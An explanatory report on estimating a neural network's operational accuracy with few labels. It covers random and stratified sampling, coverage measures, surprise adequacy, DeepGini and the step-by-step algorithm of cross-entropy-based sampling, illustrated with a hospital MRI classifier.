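# Cross-entropy-based sampling and other ways to estimate a neural network's accuracy from few labelled inputs

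## The problem: measuring accuracy when labels are expensive

A neural network is a program that learns a task, such as classifying images, from examples. Its accuracy is the share of inputs for which it gives the right output. To measure accuracy, someone has to supply the right outputs, called labels, and compare the network's outputs with them. When labels are expensive, testers can afford to label only a small part of the data. Test selection methods are designed to choose a part on which the network's accuracy is close to its accuracy on the whole. These methods draw on the statistics of sample surveys and on software testing, where engineers have long estimated the reliability of programs from a limited number of test runs.

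*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a hospital that wants to adopt a network to classify MRI images as malignant or benign. A foreign company trained the network on proprietary images, so the hospital has to check how well it works with local patients and scanners. The hospital can easily get images by scanning patients and volunteers. Labelling them is expensive because it takes specialists, laboratory tests and sometimes a biopsy, in which a doctor cuts out tissue for examination, so the hospital benefits from needing fewer labels.

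Medical networks tend to get worse after such a move, by amounts that are hard to foresee. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reviewed six studies that tested CT or MRI models both on data like those used in development and on data from elsewhere. The area under the curve, the chance that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, fell by a median of about 0.03. For one prostate MRI system, it fell from 0.95 to 0.91. The share of patients without a fracture whom a neck fracture model correctly cleared dropped from 94% to 70% when it was tested on older trauma patients, though that study used hand-picked cases and the reviewers rated its risk of selection bias as high.

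Moving classifiers to a new hospital can also raise some detection rates while lowering others. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two chest X-ray classifiers on images from one American hospital and tested them at Stanford and Hanoi, keeping the original decision thresholds. At Stanford, one classifier caught 0.8% of edema cases, compared with 42.4% at the original hospital. The other caught 70.0% of cases of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, compared with 49.5% at the original hospital. A hospital therefore can't just subtract a standard amount from the vendor's accuracy figure, and has to measure accuracy on its own images.

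### A model, N inputs and a budget

The operational dataset holds N unlabelled inputs collected where the model is used. Write h_i = 1 if the model's output for input i is right, and h_i = 0 if it is wrong, which counts as a failure. The accuracy on the operational dataset is then

acc = (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_N) / N.

The tester picks n of the inputs, with n much smaller than N, has them labelled, and estimates acc from the n values of h. The number n is the labelling budget. Li and colleagues state the task as choosing the n inputs to minimize the estimate's error. For networks that output a number, such as a steering angle, a squared error replaces h_i and the rest of the problem stays the same.

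Hu, Guo and colleagues, in *Test Optimization in DNN Testing*, surveyed 90 papers on testing deep neural networks (DNNs) with few labels and sorted them by goal: finding as many failures as possible, choosing data for retraining, choosing the best of several models, and estimating performance. This report is about the last goal, and a method that works well for one goal can work poorly for another. For example, if 60 of 100 inputs chosen to expose failures do fail, the batch helps an engineer repair the network, but the raw 40% accuracy on it is not a sound estimate of the network's overall accuracy.

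The hospital cares about accuracy on future patients, not only on the N images it has on file. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, treat the N inputs as a random draw from a wider population and note that this adds little error as long as n is far below N. With 10,000 images and a true accuracy of 90%, the extra uncertainty is about 0.3 percentage points, a tenth of the uncertainty from labelling only 100 images. This estimate holds only if future patients resemble the ones on file.

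Fogliato and colleagues also point out that organisations usually contract out the labelling and receive all the labels at once. The organisation must then choose which inputs to label before it has any labels, using only the inputs and what the network computes from them.

### What a classifier computes

A deep neural network passes an input through a series of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. Training sets the weights. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the list of values in the last one serves as the network's internal description of the input.

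The output layer of a classifier computes one score per class as a weighted sum. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose an MRI image gets a score of 2 for malignant and 0 for benign. The exponentials are 7.39 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The predicted label is the class with the largest probability, and *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) defines that probability as the confidence. Here the network predicts "malignant" with a confidence of 0.88.

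A classifier is calibrated if, among all inputs with confidence 0.88, it gets 88% right, and likewise for every other confidence value. If the hospital's classifier were calibrated on the hospital's images, its average confidence over the operational dataset would be a good estimate of its accuracy, without any biopsies. But checking calibration on new data requires labels. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites many studies that found classifiers overconfident, along with work that places recent architectures among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions (filters that slide across an image).

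A confidence value that is wrong as a probability may still sort inputs into safer and riskier ones, though how well it does so varies. It is then useful as an auxiliary variable, a number available for every input without labelling. Chapagai and colleagues used one form of confidence, the distance of each score from the decision threshold, to compare findings that their classifiers had flagged correctly with findings flagged in error. When one of each was paired, the correct flag had the larger distance in roughly 61% to 69% of pairs, depending on the model and hospital. Chance would give 50%, so this distance provides some information about correctness, but not much. The last hidden layer provides more, since two images with the same confidence can be represented quite differently there. Cross-entropy-based sampling (CES), the method that Li and colleagues propose, uses that layer instead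 of confidence.

### Simple random sampling

The baseline is simple random sampling, which gives each of the N inputs the same chance of selection. The accuracy estimate is the share of correct outputs among the n labelled inputs.

Its error is easy to work out. A single h is either 0 or 1, with mean acc, so its variance is acc(1 − acc). Averaging n independent draws divides the variance by n:

variance = acc(1 − acc) / n.

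The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true accuracy. At an accuracy of 90%, 100 labels give a variance of 0.09/100 = 0.0009 and a standard error of 0.03, or 3 percentage points. An interval of two standard errors either side runs from 84% to 96%, which is too wide to distinguish a mediocre classifier from an excellent one. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 900 labels, because tripling the precision requires nine times as many labels.

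The formula assumes that the same input can be picked twice. If the tester never picks an input twice, the variance is multiplied by (N − n)/(N − 1), a factor that *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) includes in its account of the baseline. The factor is a negligible 0.99 for 100 inputs out of 10,000, but it falls to 0.84 for 50 out of 300.

Small random samples also reveal little about how often a very accurate model fails. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) uses a proprietary dataset of 342,035 inputs on which the deployed model fails 0.44% of the time. A random sample of 100 of those inputs has about a 64% chance of containing no failures, in which case the estimated accuracy is 100%. The error is small in percentage points, but the sample can hardly distinguish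 one failure in 200 from one in 2,000, and that difference matters a good deal for fraud detection or cancer screening.

### Bias, variance and relative efficiency

To compare selection methods, imagine that a tester repeats the whole selection many times on the same operational dataset, getting a new estimate each time. The bias is the difference between the average of these estimates and the true accuracy. The variance measures how much the estimates scatter around their own average. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared distance from the true accuracy, and it combines the two:

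MSE = variance + bias².

Its square root, the RMSE, is back in percentage points. An estimator with a standard error of 2 points and a bias of 1 point has an RMSE of √(4 + 1), or about 2.2 points, which is lower than that of an unbiased estimator with a standard error of 3 points. Bias is still a concern because, unlike variance, it may not shrink as n grows if it is built into the selection. It also can't be detected from the sample itself, which is enough to estimate the variance fairly well.

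Whether an estimator is biased depends on the inclusion probability, the chance that a given input ends up in the labelled sample. Under simple random sampling, this is n/N for every input. Zhu (2023) proves that the plain average is then unbiased. Input i contributes h_i × n/N to the sum on average, so the sum averages n × acc, and dividing by n gives acc. If some inputs are more likely to be included than others, this proof no longer applies, and the plain average is usually biased towards the accuracy on those inputs. Reweighting, which divides each result by its selection probability, can correct this.

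The relative efficiency of a method is its MSE divided by the MSE of simple random sampling at the same n, so values below 1 are better. Fogliato and colleagues, and Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, use the inverse ratio, so a value of 10 in their papers is a relative efficiency of 0.1 here. Li and colleagues interpret relative efficiency in terms of the number of labels needed. The variance of random sampling is inversely proportional to n, so a method with a relative efficiency of 0.5 does as well with n labels as random sampling does with 2n. It would need 450 labels instead of 900 to reach a standard error of 1 point, which in the hospital's case could mean 450 fewer patients undergoing surgery.

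### How information about an input reduces the variance

Why should any method beat random sampling without bias? The reason lies in the law of total variance. Let Z be something the tester can observe for every input without a label, for instance whether the model's confidence is high or low. Then

Var(h) = E[Var(h | Z)] + Var(E[h | Z]).

The first term on the right is the average variance of h among inputs with the same Z. The second is the variance between the groups, or how much accuracy differs from one value of Z to another. With random sampling, both terms add to the variance of the estimate, because a sample may by chance contain too many low-confidence inputs. If the tester fixes in advance how many inputs come from each group, only the first term remains.

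Stratified sampling does this. The tester divides the operational dataset into groups, the strata, so that every input belongs to exactly one. Let P_j be the share of the dataset in stratum j and n_j the number of labels spent there. Within each stratum the choice is random. The estimate is the sum over strata of P_j times the observed accuracy in stratum j. It is unbiased, and Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, give its variance as

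variance = sum over j of P_j² × s_j² / n_j,

where s_j² is the variance of h inside stratum j, practically acc_j(1 − acc_j) for a stratum with accuracy acc_j.

Say the hospital has 10,000 images. The model is right on 97.5% of the 8,000 images with high confidence and 60% of the 2,000 with low confidence. The overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 90%, as before, and the total variance of h is 0.09. The variance inside the strata is 0.0244 and 0.24, which averages to 0.0675 with weights 0.8 and 0.2. The remaining 0.0225 is variance between the strata. With a budget of 100 labels, the precision of the accuracy estimate depends on how the tester divides them between the strata.

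| Labels from high- / low-confidence stratum | Variance | Standard error (points) | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 0.00090 | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| 80 / 20 | 0.00068 | 2.6 | 0.75 |
| 56 / 44 | 0.00050 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| 20 / 80 | 0.00090 | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| 10 / 90 | 0.00167 | 4.1 | 1.85 |

The 80/20 division is proportional allocation, where each stratum gets labels in proportion to its size. The variance of the resulting accuracy estimate is the first term of the law of total variance divided by n. Since the second term can't be negative, this variance is never higher than that of random sampling, provided the strata are large. Fogliato and colleagues state this as a formal result. If confidence didn't predict accuracy and both strata had an accuracy of 90%, the relative efficiency would be 1.

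The 56/44 split is the best possible one for these numbers. This method, called Neyman allocation, makes n_j proportional to P_j × s_j, so large or mixed strata get extra labels. Low-confidence images are now about three times as likely to be sampled as the others, so the estimate must use the weights P_j. A plain average would give about 81% instead of 90%. Unlike proportional allocation, the 56/44 split can also be worse than no stratification at all. If both strata had an accuracy of 90%, for example, its relative efficiency would be 1.23. The bottom row of the table shows how much worse the estimate can get when doubtful inputs are sampled too heavily.

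But s_j depends on labels that nobody has yet. Kumar and Raj suggest first labelling a few inputs from every stratum as a pilot, then using the estimates of s_j from these to divide the remaining budget. A small pilot gives poor estimates, while a large one uses most of the budget before the optimal division begins. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro consider Neyman allocation generally infeasible for monitoring models in use and keep to proportional allocation.

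Experiments show both the gain and the risk. Kumar and Raj cut the variance by more than 65% in several cases. Fogliato and colleagues tested stratification on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found that it reduced the labels needed about tenfold on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and about fivefold on a set of car pictures. It did not reduce the labels needed on Dmlab Frames, a set of images from a simulated environment, because the predicted chances of success were similar for right and wrong outputs. When they estimated s_j from the model's confidence, Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than random sampling. On one photograph collection, it assigned too few labels to the highest-confidence stratum, which contained more failures than they had estimated. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro gained much less from stratification alone. On a credit-default dataset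 with 500 labels, its relative efficiency was about 0.9, which was within the margin of error of no gain.

Ideally, the model would be either always right or always wrong within each stratum. One label per stratum would then reveal the accuracy exactly, as Kumar and Raj remark. Finer strata come closer to that ideal, but each needs at least one label. Li and colleagues see this as a conflict between how well Z explains the failures and how well a small sample can represent Z. The conflict is mild when Z is a single number such as confidence, for which ten strata are enough, but severe when Z is the last hidden layer. Splitting the values of just ten neurons into high and low makes 1,024 possible strata, ten times as many as the hospital has labels.

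## How test selection moved from software to neural networks

Software testers were dividing inputs into groups and testing a few from each long before neural networks became common, because most programs accept far more inputs than anyone can try. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes two purposes of testing. In debug testing, the tester looks for inputs that make a program fail, so that programmers can repair it. In operational testing, the tester runs inputs at the rates expected in real use and waits for failures to appear. The share of runs that succeed is an estimate of the program's reliability, the chance that it works correctly in use.

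### Debug testing and operational testing

Testers looking for bugs often rely on structural coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that a set of tests executes. Branches are the alternative routes a program can take depending on some condition. A bug in a branch stays hidden if no test enters that branch. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that fails only on one particular number. If inputs are 32 bits long, a random test has a one in 4.3 billion chance of hitting that number, but a tester who sees that no test has entered the branch can write one that does.

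Testers also put tests in order, so that failures appear early in case time runs out. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) describes two common orderings. Coverage-total ranks tests by how much each covers on its own. Coverage-additional always picks the test that covers the most parts not yet covered. Suppose that test A runs statements 1 to 5 of a program, B runs 1 to 4 and C runs 6 to 8. Coverage-total gives the order A, B, C, while coverage-additional gives A, C, B, because B adds nothing after A. Adaptive random testing needs no access to the code. From several random candidates, the tester runs the one least similar to the tests already run, on the assumption that failing inputs lie close together. PACE, a later method for estimating a network's accuracy, uses a form of adaptive random testing.

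Operational testing needs an operational profile, which is a quantitative description of how people will use a system (Musa, 1993, *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*). Musa (1999) gives the example of a telephone system in which 18% of operations are answered voice calls without a pager, 17% are unanswered ones and 15% are fax calls. A tester following this profile would make 15% of the test calls fax calls.

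The two traditions were rivals. Developers using Cleanroom, a method that relies on mathematical reasoning to prevent bugs, generally skip debug testing. The testing expert Boris Beizer objected that this leads to false confidence. Frankl and colleagues judged the evidence on both sides inconclusive. In their own analysis, they found some cases where one approach produces the more reliable program and some where the other does.

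Finding more bugs does not always make a program much more reliable. A program might have one bug that affects 1% of uses and ten bugs that each affect one use in a million. Fixing all ten rare bugs would lower the failure rate only from 1.001% to 1%. A tester who runs the program 500 times on inputs sampled from real use has a 99% chance of hitting the common bug. The comparison would change if one of the rare bugs could kill someone, but Frankl and colleagues do not include the harm a failure causes in their analysis.

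Operational testers later began to select inputs in ways that departed from the profile. In *DeepSample*, Guerriero and colleagues trace this development through the adaptive testing of Cai and colleagues, which uses the results so far to choose the group of inputs for the next test. One version picks the group that most reduces the variance of the reliability estimate. This resembles Neyman allocation, except that the tester keeps updating the plan instead of fixing it after a pilot. Other testers gave inputs unequal chances of selection and corrected for this in the estimate. In *Combining Operational and Debug Testing for Improving Reliability*, Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo (2013) combined the two traditions for ordinary software. Pietrantuono and Russo later did the same for neural networks with DeepEST, which selects tests to expose failures while still estimating accuracy.

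### From code coverage to neuron coverage

Code coverage says almost nothing about a neural network. For most of the networks that Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input executed 100% of the code, since a network performs the same calculations on every input. The same input activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. Pei and colleagues therefore proposed counting neurons instead of lines of code. For a set of tests T and a threshold t, neuron coverage is

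NCov(T) = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one input in T) / (number of neurons).

In one example, a picture of a red car activates five of a small network's eight neurons, so coverage is 62.5%. The text of *DeepXplore* says a neuron is covered if at least one test activates it, and *RobOT* (2021) gives the same definition, but the formula printed in *DeepXplore* requires every test to activate the neuron.

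DeepXplore creates new tests by altering existing images. It computes how each pixel affects the output, then adjusts the image in small steps to activate a previously inactive neuron and to make one of several similar networks disagree with the others. It treats disagreement as a sign of error, so nobody has to label the image. Pei and colleagues found thousands of errors in 15 networks this way. One self-driving network correctly turned left at a bend, but steered right, into the guardrail, when the same image was slightly darker. The method can't detect an error that all the networks share. Its altered images also don't provide an accuracy estimate, because nobody knows how often such images occur in use.

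Other researchers soon proposed finer measures. The best known, k-multisection coverage, splits the range of values that each neuron took during training into k equal sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. CES later split neurons' ranges in a similar way, for a different purpose.

These measures were poor guides for choosing tests. Feng and colleagues studied LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection. With a threshold of 0.75, 22 images reached the same neuron coverage as the whole set, so coverage gave no basis for choosing among the other 9,978. Another measure, which counts the most active neurons in each layer, gives every image the same score. Ordering the images by k-multisection coverage with 1,000 sections took more than nine hours. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) also concludes that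 high coverage does not show that a testing method is effective.

### Surprise adequacy

Coverage describes a set of tests, so a tester who wants to choose individual inputs needs a score for each one. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) score an input by how different the network's internal response is from its responses to the training data. They call the list of neuron values for an input x its activation trace, α(x), and define two versions of the score.

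Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) measures how rare the trace is. With T now standing for the set of training inputs x_i, and |T| for their number,

f(x) = (1/|T|) × sum over i of K(α(x) − α(x_i)),

LSA(x) = −log f(x).

K is a bell-shaped function, largest when two traces coincide. An input whose trace lies among many training traces gets a high density f and a low LSA. Kim and colleagues limit the computation by using the neurons of one layer and dropping those whose values hardly vary. For classifiers, they compare x only with training inputs that the network puts in the same class.

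Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) measures how far the input is from its own class, relative to the gap between classes. Let x_a be the training input closest to x among those with the same predicted class. Let x_b be the training input closest to x_a among those with a different predicted class. Then

DSA(x) = distance(α(x), α(x_a)) / distance(α(x_a), α(x_b)).

Suppose the hospital's classifier predicts "malignant" for an MRI image. The image's trace lies 3 units from the nearest malignant training trace, which lies 6 units from the nearest benign one, so the DSA is 3/6 = 0.5. If the image's trace were 9 units from that malignant trace, the DSA would be 9/6 = 1.5. *DeepSample* describes the second distance as measured from x instead of x_a, so DSA values from different papers may not be comparable.

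Neither score requires labels for the new inputs, but both require the training data, which the foreign company in the hospital example does not share. LSA also works for networks that output a number, such as a steering angle, while DSA works only for networks that output classes. The calculations can be slow because the number of distances grows quadratically. *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella, 2021) presents an implementation that gives the same results in up to 97% less time.

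Kim and colleagues wanted a test set to span a range of surprise, so they divided the range into equal intervals and counted how many contained at least one test. They did not recommend testing only the most surprising inputs, because a traffic sign would surprise an animal classifier without revealing anything useful about the classifier. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) singles out surprise adequacy from the coverage measures because it can assess each input individually.

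Surprise is therefore also a possible auxiliary variable for estimating accuracy, but the evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues found that stratifying the operational dataset by surprise instead of confidence was ineffective. They suspect that a single number of this kind contains too little information. Guerriero and colleagues nevertheless adopted LSA and DSA for DeepEST, while warning that distance is unreliable when an input closely resembles many training examples but has a different label.

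### DeepGini

Feng and colleagues use only the probabilities in the output layer. If a classifier assigns probabilities p_1, …, p_C to C classes, the DeepGini score is

ξ = 1 − (p_1² + p_2² + … + p_C²).

This is the chance that two classes drawn at random with those probabilities differ. It is 0 when the network puts all its probability on one class and highest when all classes are equally likely. Feng and colleagues work through four inputs:

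| Input | Probabilities for three classes | DeepGini score | Place in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.64 | 1 |
| A | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.62 | 2 |
| C | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.54 | 3 |
| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.34 | 4 |

Ranking these inputs from lowest to highest confidence would give the same order. The two orders always agree when there are only two classes, so DeepGini offers no advantage over confidence for the hospital's malignant-or-benign classifier. With three or more classes, the orders can differ. For example, probabilities of 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24 give a DeepGini score of 0.61, while 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give 0.50 despite slightly lower confidence.

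Feng and colleagues scored each ordering from 0, if all failures come last, to 1, if they all come first. A random order scores about 0.5. On the MNIST images with LeNet-5, DeepGini scored 0.984, while the orderings based on neuron coverage and surprise coverage scored between 0.023 and 0.658, so some were far worse than random. Hu and colleagues cite later comparisons in which simple scores computed from a network's output also beat surprise adequacy and neuron coverage at finding failures.

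### Operational testing becomes accuracy estimation

Operational testing needed fewer changes to work for neural networks. Testers estimate accuracy instead of reliability, and they use an operational dataset instead of an operational profile. A telephone company has to estimate how often customers will send faxes to build its profile, but a hospital can build a dataset by collecting the scans it makes. According to *DeepSample*, Li and colleagues were the first to use sampling to estimate a network's accuracy in operation.

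The older complaint about operational testing also carried over to neural networks. A representative sample of 100 inputs for a network with 99% accuracy contains one failure on average, so engineers label about 99 inputs that reveal little about what to repair. Guerriero and colleagues call this the imitation bias of operational testing. They add that if the inputs change after testing, a sample representative of the old inputs may overestimate accuracy. But a sample rich in failures from the old data does not show how common the new inputs will be either, so this argument for seeking failures is weaker than the first.

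### What did not carry over

A program's branches are meaningful to testers because a bug in a branch puts the inputs that enter it at risk. A neural network has no such branches or paths, and Li and colleagues consider its neurons too hard to interpret to serve as substitutes.

A single failure is also less useful for repairing a neural network than for repairing ordinary software. Even in software, the fault can be hard to identify. Frankl and colleagues note that countless different changes could remove the same failure, so in practice programmers define the fault by the change that fixes it. A network has no faulty line to rewrite, so engineers usually retrain it on more data. This changes weights that every input shares and can create new failures elsewhere. Engineers also expect some failures from the start, because a network trained until it makes no errors on its training examples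 may have memorised them instead of learning patterns that hold for new data.

A few lines of code can check whether a program has sorted a list correctly, but someone has to label an image before a tester can tell whether a network classified it correctly. According to Feng and colleagues, labelling ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs, took more than 49,000 workers about nine years. DeepXplore avoids this work only by using disagreement between networks in place of the right answer.

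Li and colleagues conclude that the usual reasons for debug testing, including the need to find rare bugs in systems that must be highly reliable, don't apply to networks. This goes too far, because some rare failures are worth finding. One example is the self-driving network that steers into a guardrail when the light changes, a failure that lowers an accuracy figure no more than a harmless mistake does. Their argument is stronger against using the number of failures found to measure how well a network works.

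### What coverage has in common with stratified sampling

Although Li and colleagues doubt the value of neuron coverage, they take two ideas from structural coverage. The first is homogeneity, meaning that inputs that run the same part of a program tend to succeed or fail together, so testing many of them is wasteful. The second is diversity, meaning that testers should test every part, since any of them may contain a rare error.

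Both ideas have counterparts in stratified sampling. Homogeneous parts are strata with little internal variance, and visiting every part means labelling inputs from every stratum. Unlike stratified sampling, coverage ignores the size of the parts. If 95% of the hospital's scans fall in one part and 5% in another, one test in each gives full coverage, but averaging the two results would give the small part ten times its proper weight. Li and colleagues show that if all parts are equally common, minimizing the CES objective leads to maximizing coverage.

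Homogeneity is harder to achieve in networks. Adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a network, occur throughout the parts that neuron coverage defines. A part can therefore contain both successes and failures, so testing one input in it reveals little about the others.

### Why the likeliest failures give the wrong accuracy

Suppose a hospital has ten MRI images and its classifier gets eight right. The four images that DeepGini scores highest include both errors. If the hospital labels only these four, a plain average gives an accuracy of 50% instead of 80%. Labelling the next two images raises the estimate to 67%, and labelling eight in total raises it to 75%. The estimate reaches 80% only when the hospital has labelled all ten, so selection has not reduced the number of labels needed.

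Reweighting can't correct this, because the method always takes the highest-scoring images. The others have an inclusion probability of zero, so no weighting of the sample can account for them.

The hospital can still favour doubtful images if it leaves every image some chance. Suppose it draws one at random, giving each of the four doubtful images a probability of 0.15 and each of the other six a probability of 1/15. Averaged over many such draws, the unweighted result is

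2 × 0.15 + 6 × 1/15 = 0.70,

because two doubtful images and all six others are right. The reweighted estimate divides each correct result by ten times its selection probability. A correct doubtful image then counts as 0.67 and a correct clear one as 1.5, so the average becomes

0.30 × 0.67 + 0.40 × 1.5 = 0.80.

The estimate is now unbiased, though a single draw is still far too little to rely on.

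Hu and colleagues define the ideal subset for fault detection as the one with the lowest possible accuracy, and the ideal subset for performance estimation as the one whose accuracy is as close as possible to that of the whole dataset. These goals conflict. With five labels for the ten MRI images, the best sample for fault detection includes both errors and has 60% accuracy, while the best sample for estimation includes exactly one and has 80% accuracy, the same as for all ten.

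### Where researchers have put their effort

Of the 90 papers in the survey by Hu and colleagues, which runs up to July 2023, 43 come from software engineering and 32 from machine learning. The rest come from other fields or were preprints. The two communities divide their effort differently among the survey's four goals:

| Goal | All papers | Software engineering | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
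| Fault detection | 46% | 50% | 39% |
| Retraining | 19% | 35% | 3% |
| Model selection | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| Performance estimation | 32% | 12% | 55% |

The percentages count goals rather than papers, since some papers pursue more than one. About 79% of the machine learning papers on estimation try to predict accuracy without any new labels, for instance from how often two networks disagree. The large share for estimation in machine learning therefore does not mean that the field has produced many ways to choose which inputs to label. Software engineers mostly do select inputs to label. The two communities also rarely test their methods against each other's. Hu and colleagues found only two machine learning papers that used a software engineering method as a baseline.

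They identify pitfalls in the research on each goal. In fault detection, some papers report the share of selected inputs that fail, but this measure can't distinguish between good methods when the dataset contains more failures than the budget allows to be labelled. With 1,000 failures and a budget of 100 labels, two methods can both score 100% even if one would find all the failures much sooner than the other. Methods that select inputs by uncertainty also miss those the network gets wrong with high confidence, and they waste labels on those it gets right with low confidence.

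Nearly half of the retraining papers tested the retrained network on the same pool they had chosen the new training examples from, so the results may look better than they would on fresh data. Retraining only on the selected inputs can also make a network worse on the kind of data it handled well before. The papers on model selection did not check whether estimating each network's accuracy and ranking the networks by those estimates would work just as well.

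Two of the pitfalls concern accuracy estimation directly. About a third of these papers used only data resembling the training data, and none of the software engineering papers tested naturally occurring shifts, such as photographs from new cameras. That is a serious gap for cases like the hospital's. The papers on selecting inputs to label also did not compare their methods with label-free ones. Hu and colleagues say that label-free methods can do better, but they cite their own method, Aries, as evidence. Aries assumes that a model is about as accurate on new inputs as on old ones at the same distance from the boundary between classes.

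## Cross-entropy-based sampling step by step

Stratified sampling fails when there are more strata than labels, which soon happens when a tester looks at more than a handful of neurons. In cross-entropy-based sampling (CES), the tester instead looks, without using strata, for a small sample in which each neuron of the last hidden layer takes high, middling and low values about as often as it does over the whole operational dataset. The share of correct answers in that sample is the accuracy estimate.

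A hospital using CES would first run the network on all its unlabelled images and store the values of the last hidden layer. It would then choose n images whose values match those of the full set, have doctors label them, and count how many the network got right. The choice doesn't depend on the labels, so the hospital can order all the labelling at once. Unlike surprise adequacy, CES doesn't need the training images. It does need the last hidden layer's values, so the hospital couldn't use it if the network's vendor sold access only to the final predictions.

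### Why the last hidden layer

Li and colleagues use this layer partly because they expect its values to be more stable than the predictions when the data drift. They also point to transfer learning, in which engineers reuse a trained network for a new task and retrain only the output layer. This would not work if the hidden values were useless on the new data. But transfer learning supports their choice only indirectly. Engineers who retrain an output layer have labels for the new task, and a layer can be useful for learning new predictions without showing where the current ones fail.

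Another reason is that the network computes its prediction directly from this layer, as weighted sums of the neurons' values. Two images with identical values therefore get the same predicted label and the same confidence, so the exact values explain at least as much of the variance in correctness as confidence does. But they don't fully determine whether an answer is right. If a malignant and a benign image produce the same values, the network gives both the same label and gets one of them wrong.

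The remaining reason is that researchers believe neurons in the last hidden layer are less correlated with each other than neurons in earlier layers. Li and colleagues take this from earlier research, and the method could not run without a simplification that depends on it.

They also tried other layers and report that the last hidden layer worked best. In *Practical Accuracy Estimation for Efficient Deep Neural Network Testing*, Chen, Wu and colleagues describe the trade-off between layers. Layers near the input hold basic features, while layers near the output capture the relation between inputs and labels more precisely but are more specific to the network and take longer to compute. Testers can also use CES on networks that output a number, such as steering networks, because these have a last hidden layer even though they have no confidence value.

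### Turning neuron values into shares

The tester divides each neuron's output range into K sections of equal width. Li and colleagues use K = 20. The sections contain different numbers of inputs. For example, if a neuron outputs zero for most images, most of the dataset falls in its lowest section.

Let S be the operational dataset and T the sample. For one neuron, P_S(j) is the share of S that falls in section j, and P_T(j) is the share of T that does. The cross-entropy compares the two sets of shares:

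H(P_S, P_T) = − sum over j of P_S(j) × log P_T(j).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The cross-entropy is lowest when the sample has the same shares as the dataset. This minimum is the entropy of P_S, which depends only on the dataset. The amount by which the cross-entropy exceeds it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how far one distribution is from another.

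### From combinations of neurons to single neurons

Ideally, the sample would match the dataset on all neurons jointly. Each input would then belong to a combination of sections, one for each neuron, and the cross-entropy would be a sum over all combinations. With m neurons and K sections per neuron, there are K^m combinations, or about ten trillion for ten neurons with 20 sections each.

The hospital's 10,000 images can occupy at most 10,000 of these combinations, and a sample of 100 can reach at most 100. Every occupied combination that the sample misses has P_T = 0. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if the images occupy more than 100 combinations, every possible sample of 100 has an infinite cross-entropy. Leaving out the missed combinations doesn't help. If each image occupies a different combination, all samples of 100 get the same score, so the tester has no basis for choosing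 among them. The tester also can't invent images to fill the gaps, because the hospital wants to know the accuracy on real ones.

Li and colleagues therefore treat the neurons as independent. The share of inputs in a combination is then the product of the shares for the single neurons. A logarithm turns a product into a sum, so the joint cross-entropy becomes the sum of the cross-entropies of the single neurons. Dividing by m gives the quantity that CES minimizes:

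average CE(T) = (1/m) × sum over neurons i of H(P_S for neuron i, P_T for neuron i).

For ten neurons, the tester now has to compare 200 shares instead of ten trillion.

This can go wrong even if the neurons are independent in the dataset. Suppose two neurons are each either high or low, and a quarter of the dataset falls into each of the four combinations. A sample of two high-high images and two low-low images matches the distribution of each neuron exactly, since each is high half the time. If the network is right on only those two combinations, the estimate is 100%, but the true accuracy is 50%. The simplification requires the neurons to be independent in the sample too, and minimizing the average cross-entropy does not ensure that.

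Matching each neuron separately is enough if each one adds a separate amount to the chance of a right answer. The average chance over a set of inputs then depends only on how often each neuron's value falls in each section, so a sample with the right shares has the right expected accuracy. The class scores nearly behave this way because they are weighted sums of the neurons' values. A sample that matches every neuron will therefore have about the right average score for each class, with an error that depends on how wide the sections are. But correctness also depends on the true label, and its relationship to the scores is more complicated than a sum, so a good match on the neurons gives only a partial guarantee about accuracy.

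### The algorithm

Checking every possible sample would take far too long, so the tester builds one up in steps:

1. Choose 30 inputs at random as the starting sample.
2. Draw 300 groups of five inputs at random.
3. For each group, calculate the average cross-entropy of the sample with that group added.
4. Add the group that gives the lowest value, then go back to step 2 until the sample contains n inputs.

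If fewer than five places remain at the end, the last groups are smaller. Li and colleagues compare the procedure to a random walk. The tester never removes an input, so the inputs from an unlucky start stay in the sample. Later groups can compensate for them because each score covers the whole sample, not just the new group.

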